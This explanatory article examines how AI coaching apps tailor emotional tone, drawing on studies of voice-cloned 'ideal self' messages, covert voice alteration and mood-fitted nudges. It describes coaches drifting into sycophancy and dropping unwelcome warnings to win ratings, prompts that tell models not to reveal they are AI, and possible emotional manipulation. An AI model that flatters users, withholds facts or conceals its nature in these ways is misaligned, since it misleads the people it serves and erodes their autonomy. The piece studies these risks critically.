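# Adjusting the emotional tone of AI coaching messages to each user: manipulation, flattery, dependence and safeguards

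## What it means to tune the tone of a coaching message

A coaching message is a short text or audio clip meant to help someone pursue their own goal, such as exercising more, studying for an exam or starting again after a failure. Older apps mostly sent the same fixed sentences to every user. A large language model (LLM), an AI trained on text that writes replies to written instructions, can compose a new message for each person each day and vary its tone. Tone tuning means making a message sound brighter, warmer, calmer or blunter for a particular user. Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, already lets users of its AI adviser choose between a supportive, encouraging "conversational" voice and a "direct" voice that puts more weight on goals and accountability.

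Adjusting the tone of coaching messages to each user is probably often harmless, but tone affects how people feel about themselves and about whoever is addressing them. A company that can adjust it for each person can use it to help its users, and also to pressure them, flatter them or keep them coming back.

### From prompt to message

An LLM generates a coaching message from a prompt, the written instructions it receives. The prompt contains the user's goal, a description of their current situation, and directions about tone. The developer writes the fixed part once, and software fills in the rest for each user.

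*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to generate daily exercise messages. Each day, users answered short questions, such as how confident they were of meeting their exercise goals, and wrote a few lines about their life. The basic prompt told the model to pick one of four motivational techniques, such as stressing the benefits of a walk or the downsides of skipping it. The model also had to infer the user's mood and obstacles from what they had written, then write a message that referred to those circumstances and suggested something to do. One line of the prompt told it to match its tone to the user's writing style. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) reprints a similar message, written to a student in the middle of exams. It acknowledges that exercise may feel tough, then suggests keeping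 a simple log of short walks between study sessions.

A prompt can also specify tone as a number. Fang, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*, gave users two sliders, for positivity and emotional expressiveness, each running from −3 to +3. In a system like this, the model processes the number as text and chooses words that seem to suit a "+2". Because the same words convey both tone and facts, nothing in the mechanism keeps the facts fixed when the tone changes.

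### Positivity, expressiveness and calmness

Psychologists often describe feelings by two dimensions, valence and arousal. *There is no happiness in positive affect* gives the usual definitions, in which valence runs from displeasure to pleasure and arousal from sleepy to alert. The two dimensions are the axes of the circumplex model, a map of feelings that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. *Affect and Mindfulness as Predictors of Change in Mood Disturbance*, a study of yoga for cancer survivors, offers an example for each quarter of the map: energy (pleasant, high arousal), calmness (pleasant, low arousal), tension (unpleasant, high arousal) and tiredness (unpleasant, low arousal).

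The positivity of a message is its valence, or how favourable the feeling in it is, from bleak to cheerful. Its calmness is roughly low arousal, though a weary message is also low in arousal without being calm. Expressiveness, which is not on the map of valence and arousal, is how strongly a message displays feeling, whatever the feeling is, so a message can be vividly gloomy or vividly glad. In practice, making a message more expressive tends to make it less calm, because sighs and exclamation marks add agitation as well as display.

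The map describes what people feel, but when someone calls a message positive, they mean the feeling its wording expresses. That may differ from the feeling it produces in the reader. For example, a cheerful message can irritate someone who has had a bad day.

In an invented example, Maya has entered a 10-kilometre race six weeks away and planned three runs a week. This week she missed all three. Her coaching app has two facts and one piece of advice to convey: she missed the runs, she probably won't be ready if she misses another week, and she should run for 20 minutes tomorrow.

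| Tone | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain (neutral, inexpressive) | You missed all three runs this week. If you miss another week, you probably won't be ready for the race. Run for 20 minutes tomorrow. |
| Cheerful (positive, expressive) | Okay, all three runs got away from you this week! Another week like that and you probably won't be ready for the race, but you can still turn this around. Twenty minutes tomorrow. Go get it! |
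| Gentle (mildly positive, calm) | Weeks like this happen. You missed all three runs, and after another week off you probably won't be ready for the race. Tomorrow, just run for 20 minutes. |

The facts and the advice are the same in every version, but the tone changes the emphasis. The cheerful version states that Maya can still recover, which a reader of the plain version has to work out for herself.

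### Who sets the tone

With user-set tuning, Maya chooses the tone herself, either through a visible control, like Oura's two voices, or by telling the coach what she wants. Matt Evans, reviewing Google's AI health coach in TechRadar's *I've been using Google Health's new AI Coach for a week*, disliked its "Great job getting after it!" manner and asked it to be less encouraging and more neutral. That worked, though it could take several tries.

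With inferred tuning, the system guesses which tone suits the user from cues such as their words, voice, behaviour or past ratings. One example is the line in Hofer and colleagues' prompt about matching the user's writing. Another is a prompt in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), which told the model to personalise the tone to the user's Big Five traits (a standard set of five personality dimensions) and not to mention being an AI. Developers have a practical reason to guess, since behaviour supplies far more data than users' explicit statements. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues, classes tone among the preferences that are often stable from task to task, and points out that explicit statements are highly informative but that users make few of them.

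The developer also tunes the tone, before Maya opens the app. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training LLMs, raters choose the candidate replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this favours whatever feels supportive at that moment, and that targets for retention and usage do too. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, use "alignment myopia" to describe the underlying mistake of treating what people prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

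A single product can combine all of this. Evans's repeated requests were user-set tuning working against a default that someone else had chosen. Oura's coach offers a choice of style, and it also stores what users tell it as "memories" and uses them to personalise its replies. Users can view and delete these memories.

### What the tone is tuned to

Whoever sets the tone must also decide what to aim for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing what a model should adapt to as a central challenge of personalisation. A coaching message could be adapted to at least four things, and in Maya's case they would lead to different tones.

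She asked for bluntness when she set up the app, so her stated preference favours the plain message. Tonight she wrote that she feels useless, and her current mood favours the gentle one. Going by her ratings, cheerfulness has worked before, as she nearly always gives it five stars. Her long-term interest is in being fit to run the race, and perhaps in still being a runner next year. That favours whichever message conveys the warning in a form she can act on, and it is not obvious which of the three that is.

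None of these targets is clearly the right one. A stated preference is Maya's own decision, but she made it in a good week. It makes sense for the coach to consider her mood, but mood alone shouldn't decide the tone. One participant in Hofer and colleagues' study, who enjoyed being compared with others, said the same message could be "beneficial or detrimental" depending on mood.

"What has worked" sounds the most scientific of the four and may be the most slippery, since it depends on how one measures working. In part of Hofer and colleagues' study, an algorithm learned which motivational technique to use, and its only evidence was how helpful users rated each message from 1 to 5. People can find a message helpful and stay on the sofa. Xu and colleagues' formula for personalisation has the same gap in it. In simplified form, the system looks for the way of behaving, π, that maximises

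E[R<sub>u</sub>(τ)],

where τ is the whole course of its dealings with user u, R<sub>u</sub> is a score for how well they went for that user, and E stands for the average to be expected. They describe R<sub>u</sub> as feedback reflecting the user's "satisfaction or alignment". Everything hangs on that "or". If R<sub>u</sub> is a star rating, the optimal coach for Maya is a cheerful one. If it is minutes spent in the app, the optimal coach is one she wants to keep talking to, and if it is runs completed by race day, the coach may have to annoy her.

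Philosophers describe a version of this problem as the gap between a person's revealed preferences, which their behaviour shows, and their informed preferences, which are what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats behaviour as accessible evidence, useful to a system that must react in real time, but describes satisfying revealed preferences as perhaps only "a very weak proxy" for happiness or autonomy. Maya's habit of opening the app every evening for comfort reveals a preference, but she might not endorse that preference if she saw the habit charted next to her missed runs.

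Long-term interest is also a difficult target. The results arrive late and are hard to observe, so, as Anderson and colleagues explain, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Someone must also decide what Maya's long-term interest is. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between a person's present and future selves, and leaves open how much the future self should count. Maya would find it unbearable if her coach always favoured her future self, and she would be entitled to switch it off.

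There is some evidence that a model under pressure increasingly favors a user's immediate preference over their long-term goal. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built 250 scenarios in which the two conflict, such as wanting extreme workouts but needing to avoid injury. One copy of an LLM defended the goal while another, playing the user, argued back for ten rounds. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on, and more often still when the simulated user filled its arguments with personal experience. Real users may argue less persistently, but a coaching app that remembers everything Maya says will collect this kind of personal detail.

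### When the bad news disappears

Suppose now that Maya's app learns from ratings, and that she gives low ones to any message that mentions the race going badly. After a month the gentle message might read like this (also invented):

> Weeks like this happen, and rest is part of training. You've put so much heart into this, and race day is going to feel wonderful. Tomorrow's run is just 20 minutes.

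The message still contains the advice, but it now only hints at the missed runs and leaves out the warning. No sentence is flatly false, yet Maya can no longer learn from her coach that she is one week from being unready.

Kelley and Riedl distinguish affective alignment, which is adaptation in emotional validation, empathy and tone, from epistemic alignment, which is adaptation in what the model asserts and how firmly it holds to it. They argue that personalisation should ideally change only the first. The three messages in the table stay more or less within that limit, and the rewritten one does not. Their results suggest that the two kinds of alignment don't always change together. They gave nine LLMs questions from people seeking personal advice, with and without a description of a made-up user, and had another model compare the answers. The answers written with the description were more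 emotionally validating in about 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only about 27%. In debates, however, a description of the user made the models more open to that user's opinion about 70% of the time. A kinder message can therefore be just as candid, though it isn't always, and the model's role seems to matter.

The rewritten message is an example of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Anderson and colleagues define it as "unjustified agreement or endorsement" and distinguish it from empathic support. By that definition, the gentle message in the table is not sycophantic. Everyday usage is looser. Evans called the Google coach's tone sycophantic, but he was objecting to its hollow enthusiasm rather than to any factual error.

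Manipulation is influence that is hidden from a person's judgement, bypasses it or exploits its weaknesses, though accounts differ on which of these is essential. Manipulation doesn't require flattery. If the app had detected that Maya gives in to guilt when she is tired, and saved a disappointed-sounding message for late on Sunday evening, she could reasonably object even if every word of it were true.

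Emotional dependence means continuing to want or need contact with a system despite enjoying it less or getting no benefit from it. It would become apparent over months rather than in any single message, if Maya came to open the app for reassurance after each missed run and eventually stopped running. Denton and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, connect such dependence with endless affirmation and suggest that it may lower people's tolerance for disagreement and for delays in reassurance. The same review reports that AI companions can improve well-being in people who already have a moderate circle of friends, so regular use alone is not a sign of dependence.

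### Human coaches do it too

A good coach speaks differently to a frightened beginner than to a complacent professional. The International Coaching Federation's *2025 ICF Core Competencies* (2025) list respecting the client's style and language, and adapting to the client, among the skills a coach should have. Coaches also display feelings they don't have. Psychologists call managing one's emotions for a job emotional labour, and *Using the Critical Incident Technique to explore situational emotional labor* gives the example of a sport coach who hides real frustration from the players to avoid escalation. Human coaches do both, so neither adjusting the tone nor displaying a feeling that isn't there can be what is wrong with an AI coach.

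Human and AI coaching differ in the checks on how tone is adjusted. The same competencies have coaches work towards the outcome the client wants and revisit the coaching agreement when necessary, which gives the client a regular chance to say that the approach isn't working. Maya has no such conversation with the people who trained her app's default voice. Anderson and colleagues write that we trust mentors, coaches and therapists because they are willing to tell us what we would rather not hear. A human coach who stopped doing so would also see the effect fairly soon, when Maya struggled on race day. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did, though a company that also makes the tracker on Maya's wrist can see whether she ran.

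## A system with sliders for positivity and expressiveness

Maya's coach stopped giving her bad news because software used her ratings to adjust its tone without showing her. A slider makes this adjustment visible to the user. Fang and colleagues built Emotional Self-Voice, a system with sliders for positivity and expressiveness, at the MIT Media Lab and two universities in Singapore. It delivers each message in a clone of the user's voice, as though a better version of the user were speaking.

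The idea comes from self-discrepancy theory, which holds that people are motivated by the gap between who they are and their ideal self, the person they would like to be. Some therapeutic exercises ask people to imagine this ideal self facing a problem, but not everyone can picture or hear it vividly. Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether software could supply an image or voice.

### From a typed setback to a cloned voice

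The user first types a setback and five adjectives for how their ideal self would face it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes what that ideal self would say, in the first person and at most two sentences. Speech software from Hume AI reads the text aloud with feeling. Software from ElevenLabs then converts the recording into the user's voice, which it has cloned from a sample of about a minute. To give the clone some emotional range, users read cheerful sentences about a new job and sad ones about a lost pet. The whole process takes about 30 seconds per sentence.

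The sliders change only the text. Hume's speech software gave developers no direct control over vocal emotion, which depended largely on the wording. Fang and colleagues therefore allowed GPT-4o to add sighs and fillers such as "well" and "uh". Raising the expressiveness slider produces a more emotional script, which the speech software reads with more emotion.

Other instructions in the prompt limit the sliders' effect. After a failure, the model must help the user reframe what happened and be resilient. For a habit the user is struggling to form, it must speak as someone whose identity already includes the habit, using the template "I am a ... person". In both cases it must express emotion "saliently", even if the user has set expressiveness to −3. In the habit prompt, the five adjectives also take priority over the sliders.

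Suppose Maya types in her three missed runs and describes her ideal self as disciplined, honest, patient, tough and consistent. With both sliders at zero, she might hear herself say (these messages are invented):

> Okay, I missed all three runs, and yeah, that stings. But I'm someone who learns from a bad week, so tomorrow I run.

With positivity at −2, she might hear:

> Ugh, I planned three runs and didn't do any of them, and I'm running out of weeks. I don't like it, but I can still run tomorrow.

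The second message is gloomier, but it still ends in resilience, because the prompt requires that at every setting.

### Sixty people, two setbacks

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 60 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each participant wrote about a goal they had failed to reach and a habit they were finding hard to establish. They then rated their feelings, chose five adjectives for their ideal self, went through one of three exercises and rated their feelings again. Twenty people imagined what their ideal self would say, 20 read a message that GPT-4o had written for them, and 20 read such a message and also heard it in a clone of their own voice. The session took about half an hour.

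Everyone who received a message could also use the sliders, up to three times for each setback. The experiment cannot show whether choosing the tone helped, because no group received messages with a fixed tone. Fang and colleagues also did not compare the messages produced at different settings to check that a +2 sounded more positive than a +1. They used the sliders partly to find out how people wanted their ideal selves to sound.

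### What people chose

The averages and standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the settings varied) were as follows.

| Group | Setback | Positivity, mean (SD) | Expressiveness, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Failed goal | 0.58 (2.09) | 0.95 (1.58) |
| Text and voice | Failed goal | 0.94 (1.98) | 0.94 (1.73) |
| Text only | Difficult habit | 1.47 (1.17) | 0.21 (1.72) |
| Text and voice | Difficult habit | 1.22 (1.96) | 0.89 (1.81) |

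Every average is above zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that people on average prefer more positivity and expressiveness, though they also point out how much individuals differed. With groups this small, some of the averages say little. Take positivity in the text-only group after a failure. With about 20 people, the standard error of the mean is

2.09 / √20 ≈ 0.47,

and a 95% confidence interval reaches a little over two standard errors either side of the mean, from roughly −0.4 to 1.6. The average person in this situation might want slightly less positivity than the default, or a good deal more.

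Participants' settings varied about as much as if each person had picked a whole number from −3 to +3 at random. The standard deviation was 2.09, and an even spread across those seven numbers would have given exactly 2. Some participants chose positive settings to cheer themselves up, while others chose negative ones to match what they had been through. A tone fixed at the group's average would have suited few of them.

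Preferences were clearer for habits, at least in the text-only group. Its average positivity was 1.47 (95% interval about 0.9 to 2.0), and its members agreed with one another much more. Fang and colleagues suggest that people want a motivating tone when they are looking ahead. The evidence for this is modest, because the voice group's average rose far less between the two setbacks, from 0.94 to 1.22. If the suggestion is right, an app that stores a single preferred tone for Maya will sometimes use the wrong one, because she may want a different tone on the day she misses a run than when she plans the next week.

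A user who left the positivity slider at zero after a failure still received a text written to put the failure in a better light. VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1 and counts 0.05 or higher as positive, gave the messages about failures an average of 0.57 in the text-only group and 0.65 in the voice group. A participant who set the slider to −1 may therefore have wanted a neutral message rather than a gloomy one. The settings show how people wanted to change a text that was already positive, not how positive they want messages to be overall.

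When participants explained their settings, many described balancing one quality against another, such as positivity against realism or expressiveness against calmness, but only the first quality in each pair had a slider. Participants could lower the expressiveness, but a flat message isn't necessarily soothing. Someone who wanted warmth expressed quietly could have included "calm" among the five adjectives, though it seems nobody did. The word appeared only when people described the voice they had heard.

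### Everyone improved, with or without the voice

Participants felt fairly bad after describing a failure, averaging 2.9 on a pleasantness scale from 1 to 7. After describing a difficult habit, they averaged 4.2. These ratings rose significantly after the exercise for most of the groups and setbacks. Resilience to failure rose in all three groups, as did confidence and motivation about the habit. Commitment to the habit rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

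The cloned voice did not consistently do better than the alternatives. The voice group finished with the highest ratings for confidence and motivation, and its members wrote about their habits with more self-belief ("I believe in myself", wrote one). But the differences were smaller than Fang and colleagues had expected, and people who had only used their imagination also improved. The researchers suggest that reflecting on a setback may help whatever the medium. That is plausible, but every group did some exercise between the two sets of ratings, so part of the improvement could also have come from half an hour passing, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

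The groups also differed by chance from the start. People in the voice group had a larger gap between their actual and ideal personalities (5.3, against 3.4 in the imagination group and 3.9 in the text-only group) and were somewhat less compassionate towards themselves. When Fang and colleagues sorted participants by how strongly they responded to the exercise about failure, the most responsive were on average younger, with low self-compassion and a large gap between their actual and ideal personalities. The voice's effect may therefore be slightly overstated, because the people who heard it were readier to respond to any intervention. The sorting was exploratory, but it also suggests that a message from one's ideal self has the most effect on people who are hard on themselves.

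Some participants felt worse after going back over a failure. One member of the voice group wrote, "I just feel worse having spent time thinking about it", but said of the habit exercise, "I feel more capable of taking it on". A member of the text-only group felt "triggered a bit". Imagining an ideal self was also painful for one person, because it reminded them of their flaws and of how hard it would be to change.

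People who had heard their own voice also tended to blame themselves for their failures, with answers such as "mindset and lack of commitment", while the other groups pointed more to outside circumstances. Asked how they now felt about the failure, they gave the least positive answers of the three groups, averaging 0.01 on VADER against 0.09 for text and 0.13 for imagination. The differences and the groups were small, but Fang and colleagues think the voice turned people's attention towards themselves. That could help someone who needs to take charge of a habit, but after a failure it could easily become self-reproach.

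The quality of the clone may also have made the voice less effective. Participants rated the clone 3.9 out of 5 for audio quality but only 2.9 for similarity to their own voice. Several were amazed by the resemblance, while others thought the clone sounded monotonous.

### Sunnier than the ideal self

The messages did not quite match the selves that participants had asked for. Participants had described those selves mostly by their conduct, with adjectives such as "disciplined", "consistent" and "organized". They described the messages more in terms of emotional support and motivation, and did not use "disciplined" or "hardworking". The match was closer for habits than for failures. One participant called the message "uplifting but realistic", while another found it "a little too positive for me".

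The instruction to reframe the failure probably explains part of this. GPT-4o may also tend towards encouragement because of how OpenAI trained it, though the experiment didn't test that. Either way, users were modifying choices the developers had already made. Maya could ask for a disciplined ideal self and get a supportive one, and the positivity slider wouldn't help, because making a message gloomier doesn't make it more disciplined. She would need to change the goal in the prompt, which the sliders don't allow.

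### Whether one's own voice is more persuasive

Fang and colleagues warn that others could use this technology for unpleasant marketing or for "malicious manipulations" that exploit people's emotions and their desire to better themselves. They suspect that a message in one's own voice could make the listener more susceptible because it feels so personal. They therefore cautioned participants against acting blindly on what the AI wrote, and they call for research into the effects of regular use. They also warn of impersonation, and say that running models on their own machines would protect privacy better than the outside companies' cloud services they used.

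Their experiment did not test this warning. Every message aimed at a goal the participant had chosen, and it is still unclear whether someone who sets the sliders can be manipulated. Experiments in which researchers secretly changed how people heard their own voices offer more direct evidence about a voice's influence.

In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues altered people's voices as they talked, so that they heard themselves sounding happier, sadder or more afraid. The speakers' feelings shifted in the same direction, as measured by their own reports and by skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The researchers explain this by self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they feel partly by observing themselves, as they would observe someone else. On this account, a person who hears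 a cheerful voice and takes it for their own concludes that they feel cheerful.

Most participants did not notice that their voices had been altered. The researchers had told them nothing beforehand, as a later paper on the voice-altering software, *DAVID*, confirms. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018) report in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception* that 3 out of 109 people noticed, whereas Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) put the figure at 14% in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*. The higher figure may be the safer one, since the 2021 team includes three of the original researchers. Lund University's announcement, *The way you sound affects your mood*, suggested using the technique to change the emotional atmosphere of online meetings and games.

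Costa and colleagues had couples in separate rooms discuss a disagreement over Skype while one partner heard their own voice through headphones. For some of these listeners, software made the voice calmer by slightly lowering its pitch and softening the sound. Compared with an earlier neutral conversation, average anxiety rose with the argument in every condition except the calmer-voice one, where it fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Nobody realized that software had changed their voice, although one listener noticed it getting lower and put it down to "maybe because I'm getting sick".

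This result is tentative. The analysis covered 24 couples, and of the ten emotions measured, only anxiety changed. Anxiety also differed between people who heard their own voice and those who didn't, whatever the tone, and hearing a *calmer* voice had no statistically significant added effect. Partners who heard no playback also seemed less anxious if the other person's voice had been altered. Costa and colleagues suggest that the listeners may have begun to behave more calmly, which would mean that the software indirectly influenced someone who wasn't wearing the headphones.

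The evidence conflicts on whether the effect survives once people notice the change. In a second experiment by Costa and colleagues, 22 people debated an opponent that, unknown to them, was a recording. In one debate, they heard their own voices with the pitch lowered by 5.5%. Everyone noticed, but they still reported feeling more powerful than when they heard their normal voice (10.3 against 7.7 on a combined score). Their positive and negative emotions didn't change.

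Goupil and colleagues found the opposite for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Their 48 participants read out short scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and talked about how they would feel, while software made their voices sound happy or sad or left them unchanged. A happier voice led to more positive answers among the 31 people who did not notice the alteration, but not among the 17 who did. The effect also disappeared among people who noticed nothing but unconsciously shifted their pitch to counteract the change, as if their speech control had registered the error.

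If Goupil and colleagues are right, this kind of influence works because people mistake it for their own feeling, so telling users about it could stop it from working. Costa and colleagues advise designers to keep the alteration subtle, and suggest that software could detect anger in a user's voice or face and then calm the voice the user hears in small, growing steps. But they also insist that outside the laboratory, users should always know what the technology is for and how it works. Both conditions could be met if users agreed in advance to changes they wouldn't notice later. Costa and colleagues, however, misled their participants about the purpose of the experiments, and they leave to future work whether the method helps people who know about it.

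Emotional Self-Voice works more openly, because its users know that software wrote the message and cloned the voice. They listen to the voice without mistaking it for their own speech, so the older experiments don't show that a cloned coach can change people's moods in the same way. But people in those experiments were poor at noticing alterations to their own voice, so if a company cloned Maya's voice with her permission and later made it a little sadder on the days she skips a run, she might not notice.

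### A coach that speaks first

With Emotional Self-Voice, the user has to describe a problem and ask for a message. *Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) describes a wearable coach that speaks without being asked. A camera films what the user sees, and GPT-4o describes the scene. A second model checks whether the scene is relevant to the user's goals. If it is, and the moment seems right, the user hears a short remark in their own cloned voice through headphones, typically within a second.

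In one scenario, a user who wants to eat well reaches for a soda and hears, "My body deserves better than this". In another, a user falters while asking for a promotion. The voice supplies a line about managing project deadlines, and the user repeats a fuller version of it to the boss. The developers wrote the scenarios to illustrate the system and report no trial with users. Their paper cites the earlier experiment as showing significant gains in confidence, motivation and resilience, but omits that the people who used only their imagination also improved.

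Mirai shifts several decisions from the user to the software. At set-up, the user provides goals and the characteristics of an ideal self. After that, the developers' prompt sets the speaking style, and the software predicts what the user is about to do and decides when to step in. The prompt also forbids the model from saying it is an AI assistant. A remark made as someone reaches for a soda could be more useful than one made at breakfast, but a snack company would also value the chance to speak to the user at that moment.

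Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues acknowledge a tension between timely interventions and the user's control. They suggest an indicator light to make the recording more obvious, and they want a long-term study of people who regularly hear an idealised version of themselves. Such people might take on the good traits they hear, feel a growing conflict between the voice and who they are, or stop listening.

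### A week of exercise

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cloned voice changes what people do. Every day for a week, 28 people in China did wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall) and crunches until they could do no more. Ten first listened to a message in their own cloned voice, nine watched a video in which software had put their face on a fitter person's body, and nine received ordinary instructions.

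The audio closely followed the design of Emotional Self-Voice. GPT-4o received almost the same prompt as in the earlier habit exercise, but could write up to four sentences instead of two. Each day, participants named a goal, gave five words for their ideal self and set the message's positivity and emotional intensity on scales from −3 to +3. Calmness again had no separate scale. He and colleagues compared exercise results between groups but not between tone settings, so their study cannot show whether people did more crunches with a cheerful voice than with a restrained one.

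The voice did not reliably improve performance. By the end of the week, the audio group's performance relative to each person's first day was an estimated 47 percentage points lower than the ordinary-instruction group's on wall-sits and 24 points higher on crunches. Both estimates were very uncertain, and neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary-instruction group improved steadily through practice alone. Video had a significant advantage on crunches but not on wall-sits.

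Participants' comments help explain why the audio disappointed. Many found it funny or distracting. One described it as a little unnatural, with "interjections and long pauses", the kind of touches the prompt had invited to make the speech more expressive. Some thought the cloned voice didn't sound like them. When people speak, they hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, which makes it seem warmer and lower than on a recording, so even an accurate clone can sound wrong to the person it copies. Others forgot the message as soon as the exercise began.

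The comparison also somewhat favored video. The audio group heard its message once, before both exercises, whereas the video group watched a clip before each. Wall-sits and crunches depend on posture, which is easier to show than to describe. With ten listeners, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm, but it provides no evidence that the better mood people reported after half an hour with Emotional Self-Voice carries over into exercise.

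He and colleagues treated cloning as a sensitive procedure and first obtained explicit written consent from the participants and from the people whose bodies appeared in the videos. The consent limited the material to use in the study, ruled out commercial use, and specified how long the researchers would store it. Participants in Fang and colleagues' experiment also agreed to the cloning beforehand. Both procedures gave people a say over the copying of their voice, but did not cover how the copy should speak to them or what months of listening to it might do. Further safeguards for cloned selves would have to address those questions. He and colleagues later ran a four-week study in which the video group stayed ahead, but its lead stopped growing after about two weeks. They had dropped the audio by then, so they did not learn how people respond to a month of encouragement in their own voice.

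## Trials of daily coaching messages fitted to mood and personality

In He and colleagues' study, hearing encouragement in their own voice did not reliably help participants do more wall-sits or crunches. Written messages are cheaper to produce and easier to compare, because researchers can send the same person a different kind of message each day. A large benefit from fitting their tone to Maya could justify the risks of asking her for daily mood ratings or a personality test, but a system that studies her feelings in order to influence her would be harder to defend if the benefit were small.

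### Messages sorted by mood

Before LLMs, developers who wanted to fit messages to a user's mood had to write several sets in advance and choose between them by rule. *pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-week test of this approach on Moodbuster, a research platform with an online course for low mood. Users rated their mood during the day. Each morning, afternoon and evening, an algorithm decided whether to send encouragement, reassurance, practical information or nothing. For encouragement and reassurance, the software had separate lists of messages for better moods, for lower moods and for users who had given no rating.

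A user in a good mood might read, "You are making a lot of progress! You can be proud of yourself!", while one in a low mood might read, "Many people sometimes feel sad, this is nothing to worry about." The rule picked the list of messages by mood alone, so a user could be praised for progress just because they felt cheerful. It also isn't obvious that people taking a course for low mood should be told that sadness is nothing to worry about.

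The algorithm learned by trial and error which type of message to send. The score it was designed to maximise, called its reward, combined users' reading of messages with the number of mood ratings they entered. It did not include how much of the course they completed. The 27 participants were the researchers' colleagues, students and friends, who had not been chosen for low mood and knew they were testing software. They received random messages for one week, then messages chosen by the algorithm for two weeks.

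The average reward per user fell between the first week and the third at every time of day, including from 1.20 to 0.93 in the evening. El Hassouni and colleagues still conclude that their system increased use of the app, because the third-week evening figure rises to 1.40 when they exclude users who had become inactive. But that compares users who stayed active with a first-week average that includes those who later stopped. The dropouts aren't evidence against the messages either, since some participants stopped because the researchers told them to. The test cannot show whether sorting messages by mood helped, because the sorting rule stayed the same throughout and there was no comparison group.

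### Five ways of producing a message

Hofer and colleagues compared LLM messages with fixed ones in a four-week trial of 54 people, mostly young adults at a university. Each day, software randomly picked one of five methods to produce each user's exercise message. Two methods used templates written by psychologists, and three used an LLM. In some of the five methods, a bandit chose the motivational technique. A bandit is an algorithm that favours techniques that have earned good ratings but keeps trying the others.

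| How the message was produced | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Template, technique picked at random | 2.62 |
| Template, technique picked by a bandit | 2.76 |
| LLM picked the technique and wrote the message | 3.79 |
| The same, with the user's earlier messages and ratings | 3.89 |
| Bandit picked the technique, LLM wrote the message | 3.79 |

The LLM messages scored at least one point higher than the templates. Scores did not differ significantly among the three LLM methods, so the more sophisticated ways of choosing a technique brought no clear improvement in users' ratings.

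It is less clear how much of the LLM's lead came from tone. The prompt told the model to match the user's style. It also told the model to refer to what the user had written, which a template could not do. Interviews with nine participants suggest that the second instruction mattered more. One had written a whole paragraph and received a request to record the minutes they had walked. Someone who mentioned the death of a close relative got a generic reply. That reply was cold, but a warmer template would still not have addressed what the person said. By contrast, a participant who'd had a bad day praised a message that "sympathised with me" and then gave steps suited to the situation. The trial is good evidence for responding to what users write, but it doesn't show whether matching their tone adds anything.

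It also shows how a coach can become more positive without anyone asking for it. When the LLM chose the technique, it stressed the benefits of exercise in 60 to 70% of its messages. Users rated messages about benefits 3.74 on average and messages about the harms of inactivity 2.93. Part of that gap arises because the LLM's messages were better liked and more often about benefits, but about half a point remains after the analysis adjusts for the method. A coach that learned only from such ratings could learn to stop mentioning risks, as Maya's did. Leaving them out might sometimes be right, because the earlier research that Hofer and colleagues review consistently supports messages about the benefits of exercise and is divided on warnings. But some warnings contain facts the user needs, such as how close Maya is to being unready for her race.

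The bandit kept all four techniques in use, and the interviewees liked the variety. One thought that people choosing for themselves were "only gonna stick to like one type". This is a fair objection to relying entirely on users to set the tone. With a slider, Maya can choose what she already prefers, but she may never discover that another approach suits her better.

### Fitting messages to personality

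*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* describes a more ambitious attempt to fit messages to both mood and personality. Ninety people who intended to exercise more each recalled five moments from the past week and described them in detail, including their mood, stress and activity. Eight versions of a system based on GPT-4o then decided whether each moment suited an exercise message and, if so, wrote one. Four of the versions also received the person's Big Five personality scores. Participants rated the 2,345 messages for qualities such as relevance, appropriateness and professionalism, and reported how the messages made them feel.

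The analysis separates the effect of a single fitted message from the effect of receiving many. In simplified form, it predicts person i's rating of message j as

baseline<sub>i</sub> + a(x<sub>ij</sub> − x̄<sub>i</sub>) + b x̄<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the message was fitted to personality and 0 if it wasn't, and x̄<sub>i</sub> is the share of fitted messages among all those the person received. The number a measures whether people rate fitted messages higher than the unfitted ones they also received. The number b measures whether people who received a larger share of fitted messages give higher ratings overall.

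The estimate of a was close to zero on all 17 outcomes, so people comparing individual messages saw no advantage in the ones written for their personality. The estimate of b was clearly different from zero on 14 outcomes. For most measures of quality, the model predicted scores about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale for people with the largest share of fitted messages than for those with the smallest. The explanation suggested in the paper is that rapport builds gradually, as it may between two speakers who adapt to each other's way of talking.

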